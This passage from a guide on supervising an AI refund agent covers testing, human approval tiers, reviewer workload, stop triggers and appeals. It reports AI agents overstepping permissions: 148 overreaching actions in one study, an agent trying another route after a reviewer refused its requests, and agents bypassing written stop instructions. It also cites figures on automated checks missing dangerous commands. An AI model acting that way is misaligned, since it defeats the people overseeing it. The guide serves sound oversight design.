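
The vendor should tell the retailer how many test cases it used, how it chose them, whether it had used the same cases to adjust the agent, and how results varied between runs and between groups of customers. It should report how common and how serious errors were, not only an overall score. The contract should give the retailer a test copy of the agent, full logs, notice of changes to the model, and time to test a new version before it goes live.

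The retailer may struggle to get all this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops held by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Participants described poor visibility into outside companies' applications, difficulty keeping up with vendors' rapid releases, and a lack of standards for monitoring. A retailer that can't get advance notice of changes should at least run a short fixed set of test claims every day, which would reveal large changes quickly.

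Even good vendor evidence can't replace the retailer's own test, because a benchmark uses other policies, data and customers. The headline score also depends on what the benchmark counts. In *InsClaimBench*, models correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48% to 73%. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test on customer-management systems, agents followed the rules in 85% to 95% of the tasks designed to check this. Neither benchmark shows how often the retailer's agent would accuse an honest customer. Benchmark results are more useful for choosing which two or three agents to test.

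### How much testing is worth paying for?

If establishing the truth about a claim takes ten minutes of staff time, 300 claims take 50 hours and 3,000 take 500. Fifty hours is easy to justify if it prevents an agent from refusing 20 honest customers every month. Five hundred hours is harder to justify for preventing unnecessary requests for a photo, but reasonable for preventing mistaken account restrictions that could leave people without goods they paid for.

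Zhang and Esposito offer an approximate rule for how often to repeat a test. The best interval between tests grows with the square root of the test's cost, and shrinks with the square root of the harm from errors and of the speed at which the agent changes. If errors become four times as harmful, the retailer should test twice as often. The rule includes only the deployer's own losses, so the retailer would test too rarely unless it added the harm to its customers.

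Testing also has to lead to fixes. The company in Zhang and Esposito's study received new scores about every two weeks but updated the live agent only three times in five months. If the retailer using the refund agent can't fix errors as fast as it finds them, it may gain more from hiring another engineer than from testing more often.

Some errors are too rare to test for. To support a claim that the agent leaks the whole customer database in fewer than one in a million cases, the retailer would need about three million test cases without a leak. It would do better to give the agent access to only one customer's records at a time.

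A small shop with 50 claims a month would need about six months to collect 300 honest ones. It could reasonably let the agent pay straightforward claims and leave every refusal to a person. It would still have to check that the agent opened the right account and paid the right amount, but most of the remaining mistakes would cost the shop money without leading it to accuse anyone.

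## When should a person review an agent's action, and who can stop it?

A shop with 50 claims a month can leave every refusal to a person. A large retailer can't have someone check everything its agent does, so it has to choose which actions to check and whether to check them before or after they happen. It also needs someone who can stop the agent when the checks find too many errors.

### Which actions can the agent take alone?

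*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. The deployer then forbids the most dangerous actions, lets the agent take the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the software company Dayos divides up its internal IT requests. An agent handles 60% of them alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits some of these every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

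For the refund agent, the result might look like this (the amounts are invented):

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can staff undo it? | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order or delivery record | Little, if the agent can see only that customer's data | Nothing to undo | None in advance |
| Pay a refund of up to £50 | Small loss for the retailer | Rarely worth trying | Audit afterwards |
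| Ask the customer for a photo | A few wasted minutes | No, but it hardly matters | Audit afterwards |
| Refuse a claim made after the deadline | An honest customer loses money if the date is wrong | Yes | Audit afterwards |
| Pay a larger refund | Larger loss for the retailer | Sometimes | Prior approval |
| Refuse a claim because the customer seems dishonest | An honest customer loses money and the retailer treats them as a cheat | Yes, if someone notices | Prior approval |
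| Restrict an account | The customer can't order or claim refunds | Only the restriction itself | Prior approval |
| Report a customer to the police or another company | The accusation spreads | Often not | Only a person may do it |

The table treats refusals differently depending on the reason. An agent that rejects a claim made after 200 days because the retailer's limit is 60 is only applying a limit set by a person, whereas an agent that refuses because it doesn't believe the customer is making its own judgement about them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which users wrote rules for broad categories of action. Three categories included both actions the task required and actions that went too far, so "always allow" would have let through too much and "never" would have blocked useful work.

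IMDA suggests prior approval for irreversible actions such as sending messages and making payments. A refund agent does mostly these two things, so if the retailer followed this advice literally, a person would have to review nearly every claim. A limit on each payment is more practical, but the retailer also needs a limit on the daily total. Otherwise an agent that misread the policy could pay out £50 a thousand times before the next audit.

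### Why accusations and exclusions need approval first

Staff can easily reverse a refusal or restriction, but only once they learn it was a mistake. An audit might not reveal the mistake until weeks later, after the customer has paid for a replacement.

In the retail cases, the harm also falls on someone who had no say in how much freedom the agent has. A programmer who lets an agent work unsupervised, by contrast, mostly risks their own files. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who does this for all his own coding but goes back to checking case by case when the work touches other teams.

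British data protection law takes a similar approach to important decisions. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), says that human involvement counts only if it comes before the decision takes effect, while the person can still change it. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because some customers' cases would go unchecked. According to the guidance, freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can be significant enough for these rules to apply. Losing an account with an online pharmacy might also qualify, though losing one with a clothes shop may not.

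Delivery couriers and other app-based workers in the EU have a clearer right to a human decision. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on improving working conditions in platform work* (2024), a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. The directive doesn't cover customers, so only general data protection law would limit how a delivery app blocked them.

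### How closely do people look?

Most figures on how people supervise agents come from programming, where an agent may ask its user before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they had switched from approving each step to stepping in when something went wrong. That can work for a programmer who sees the results, but nobody at the retailer sees what happens to a customer whose claim the agent has refused.

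Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. A test with 1,053 paid professional testers is more informative because one request in each session was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

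An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Using both would have raised the total blocked only from 937 to 943, because the testers rejected just six commands that the check allowed. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approval requests with the automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own systems, so real users may be more careful. Willison, a software developer and blogger, agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the check missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

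Other studies found people approving things they shouldn't have. In the experiment with users' own rules, agents took 148 actions that went too far, and users had approved 133 of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A few reports had both problems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, not from growing trust.

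Critics who call human review a formality are often right. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes this problem in recruitment. Employers said the software only supported their managers' decisions. But managers facing many applications tended to study the high-scoring candidates and reject the low-scoring ones after a glance, if they looked at all. A retailer's reviewers could easily do the same by examining large payments and accepting refusals with little or no checking.

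People seem to look harder at some requests than others. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably rejected many of those plans over preference rather than safety, but a plan at least gives people something to judge. A proposal to refuse Mrs Khan's claim, with the evidence attached, is more like a plan than like one command in a long series.

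### What a reviewer needs

The request should start with what will happen to the customer, for example that she won't get £84 back or be able to place orders. Similarly, according to IMDA, when Tencent's programming agent proposes a complicated command, it explains in plain language what the command will and won't change.

Besides the original records, the reviewer needs the customer's own message and a list of the evidence the agent looked for but couldn't find. IMDA suggests adding a confidence score, but such scores had mixed results in face matching, so the retailer should test whether one helps before relying on it.

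Besides approving or rejecting an action, a reviewer should be able to ask for more evidence or choose something milder, such as requiring a signature for the customer's next delivery. A rejection must also prevent the agent from getting a similar result another way. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests and then watched the agent try another approach. If a reviewer rejects an account restriction, the agent shouldn't be able to put all of that customer's orders on hold instead.

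IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they decide, to find out whether they are paying attention. These figures are ambiguous because reviewers would rarely need to overrule an excellent agent. As with face matching, test cases with known answers would reveal more. If reviewers approve half of the test refusals in which the courier's record shows that it lost the parcel, the retailer can't treat their approval as a safeguard, and staff should handle doubtful claims themselves until review improves.

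### How many cases can people handle?

Suppose that a large retailer's agent takes 20,000 actions a day and sends 2% of them for review, at three minutes each:

- 20,000 × 0.02 = 400 cases
- 400 × 3 minutes = 1,200 minutes = 20 hours

A reviewer who spends seven hours a day on cases can handle 140, so the retailer needs three reviewers. Together they have 21 hours, which leaves one hour for difficult cases or a busy Monday.

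If only one reviewer is on duty, 260 of the day's 400 cases are left undecided. After five such days the backlog is 1,300 cases, more than nine days' work for one person. To clear all 400 each day, the reviewer would have to decide a case every 63 seconds, which is hardly enough time to open the courier's records.

The retailer should therefore decide in advance which cases can wait. If a claim takes eight actions, 20,000 actions make up about 2,500 claims. In the earlier example, the agent flagged 71 customers in 2,000 claims, so here it would flag about 90 a day. One reviewer could handle those in four and a half hours and spend the rest of the day on large refunds.

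IMDA recommends denying an agent's action by default when no reviewer is available. This works well for a restriction, because the account stays open. For a large refund, it leaves a customer waiting for money, so the retailer needs a backup reviewer or a higher payment limit at those times. An accusation should never take effect just because a review deadline has passed.

Three minutes is probably too short to review an accusation. If the reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the 90 accusations and three on each of the other 310 cases, they would need about 30 hours a day, or five people. At an assumed £20 an hour, that costs about £610 a day, or 24p per claim. Reviewing the accusations accounts for £300 of the daily cost. On the earlier figures, about 50 of the 90 flagged customers would be honest, and if review spared 30 of them, the retailer would pay about £10 for each. That seems to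 be less than it would cost to lose a customer over a parcel that never arrived.

Review needn't delay most people, since the agent can still pay small refunds at once. Delay matters more when a real fraudster could place more orders before someone reviews the case. The agent could, for example, hold a suspicious order for up to four hours and release it automatically if nobody has reviewed it by then.

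### Who takes over a doubtful case?

Rite Aid allegedly kept watchlist entries active despite employees' reports of bad matches. Passing on a problem achieves little if the person who receives it has no deadline or no power to act. The retailer could set up three steps:

| Who | What they can do | Deadline | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line worker | Lift a restriction, block the agent's action in one case, pause all new restrictions | During the conversation, or within an hour | What the customer said, the evidence, the action taken |
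| System owner | Change a rule, cut off a data source, stop the agent | One working day, or one hour if harm is continuing | The cause, other customers affected, the fix |
| Someone outside the business unit, such as the head of compliance | Overrule the system owner, keep the agent stopped, approve a restart | Two working days, or the same day after a stop | The decision and the reasons |

These deadlines are suggestions, but a missed one should move the case to the next step automatically. Front-line workers should also be able to go straight to the person outside the unit, because the system owner may have written the faulty rule or have a bonus that depends on how much fraud is prevented. If problems can arise at night, each step needs someone on call.

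Many people should be able to pause restrictions, and very few should be able to turn them back on. A needless pause wastes some of the retailer's staff time and perhaps lets through a few fraudulent refunds. If employees have to prove a fault before they can pause anything, they will often wait too long.

### When should the retailer stop the agent?

The retailer should choose its triggers before it starts using the agent. Suppose that tests and audits lead it to expect an average of 2 serious errors a week, such as confirmed wrongful restrictions. If errors happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in a week follows the Poisson distribution:

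chance of exactly *k* errors = e^−2 × 2^*k* ÷ *k*!

A retailer would see 8 or more errors by chance in about one week in 900 (a probability of about 0.0011), or once in 17 years, so a week with 8 errors almost certainly means that something has changed.

A trigger of 8 is slow to reveal a smaller deterioration, though. The table compares it with a trigger of 5:

| Serious errors in one week | If the average is still 2 | If the average has doubled to 4 |
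|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | One week in 19 | More than one week in 3 |
| 8 or more | One week in 900 | One week in 20 |

With a single trigger of 8, the retailer might take months to notice that errors had doubled. It could instead investigate at 5 and stop the agent at 8. Only two or three investigations a year would find nothing.

Real errors aren't always independent. A single cause, like the faulty courier scanner described earlier, could produce enough errors in a day to set off the trigger, and the retailer might then need to cut off only that data source. The expected number of errors also has to rise and fall with the number of claims, which goes up at Christmas. The count also depends on somebody looking for errors, so a week with none recorded isn't reassuring if the auditor was on holiday.

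Some events should lead to a stop without any statistics:

- Someone calls the police on an innocent customer because of the agent's case file.
- The agent restricts an account without approval, or after a reviewer said no.
- The agent sends one customer's data to another.
- The agent's logs or the outcome records stop arriving.

If Claude Code's automated check blocks the agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

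### How to stop without causing more harm

Staff should switch off only as much of the agent as is needed to remove the danger. If they know that a rule about frequent returns is wrong, they can suspend that rule. If they don't know why the agent is restricting honest customers, they should take away its power to restrict anyone. Switching off a system at one location, as Sainsbury's did at East Dulwich, will rarely help with an online agent, because it usually follows the same instructions everywhere.

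Staff should stop the agent by withdrawing its access to the payment and account systems rather than by telling it to stop. IMDA prefers controls built into the system because an agent can bypass or lose track of a written instruction. Staff then need a list of unfinished cases, because the agent may have cancelled an order without paying the refund or scheduled an email accusing a customer for the next morning.

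A complete stop also harms customers who are waiting for money. At ten minutes per claim, handling 2,500 claims a day by hand would take about 60 people, and the retailer probably no longer employs them. A simpler program could pay small claims from customers who haven't claimed before, while staff handle urgent cases and everybody else gets a message about the delay. The retailer should practise this fallback, partly because employees may forget how to do work that agents have taken over, as IMDA warns.

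### Correcting decisions and hearing appeals

Once the retailer has found every decision with the same cause, it should lift the restrictions first, because they may still be causing harm. It should then pay the refunds and extend any deadlines that customers missed. If the retailer sent an accusation to a courier, another retailer or the police, it has to retract the accusation with them and ask for confirmation. It should tell everyone affected what went wrong and how to claim for losses, whether or not they complained.

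Customers also need a way to challenge decisions that the retailer still thinks are right. When software alone makes a significant decision about someone, *Rights of the data subject*, a chapter of the UK GDPR, requires that the person receive information about it and be able to give their side, get a human to intervene, and contest the result. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), this information has to cover the person's own case, not just how the system works in general. In August 2026, Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) noted that the ICO's guidance was still a draft. The ICO must also write a code of practice that courts will have to take into account.

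These four safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the original decision, although customers keep their other data protection rights. Adding a reviewer could therefore reduce a retailer's legal duties to its customers. The retailer should still offer the same appeal, because reviewers also make mistakes.

Someone who didn't approve the original decision should hear the appeal and see the full records and any new evidence from the customer. The ICO gives organisations up to a month to respond, or three months for complex or multiple requests. That is too long to keep an honest customer out of their account. During the appeal, the retailer could let the customer return goods and claim refunds while still checking new orders by hand.

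The ICO also treats frequent reversals as a possible sign of a faulty system. If customers appeal 40 refusals and win 16, somebody should check whether those 16 wrong decisions had a common cause. The 40% reversal rate may overstate the error rate across all refusals, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

### Who decides on a restart?

The head of compliance, or whoever fills that role outside the business unit, should decide whether to restart the agent, because the system owner will be under pressure to clear the backlog. Before a restart, the retailer should know the cause, have tested the fix on the failed claims and on new ones, and have corrected the earlier decisions. If nobody can find the cause, the agent could go back to paying small refunds but not be allowed to propose refusals or restrictions.

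A first week with few serious errors is weak evidence that the agent has improved. If it still averaged 4 serious errors a week, it would make 2 or fewer in about a quarter of weeks, but 8 or fewer in only about 2% of four-week periods. The retailer should therefore keep the agent's powers limited for at least a month and check more of its decisions than usual.

### What the vendor has to do

The retailer decides which actions need approval, employs the reviewers and answers to its customers. IMDA says that a deployer remains accountable even when other companies supply parts of the system. But the retailer needs the vendor's help to oversee the agent properly, so the contract should give it a way to stop the agent without calling the vendor, logs that neither the agent nor the retailer's staff can delete, and a named contact at the vendor who must respond within the retailer's deadlines.

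The vendor is also the only party that can see the same fault at several retailers. If one retailer reports that the agent confuses customers with similar names, the vendor should warn the others. It may need to stop the agent for everyone, and should then tell the retailers at once so they can start their fallback.

A vendor can also change how much review takes place. In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, so users who hadn't chosen a setting no longer had to approve each action. Judging by Anthropic's own figures, this probably made most of them safer, and company administrators could lock the setting. A retailer that relies on a person approving every account restriction should lock the setting too, and test after each update that the agent still can't restrict an account without that approval.
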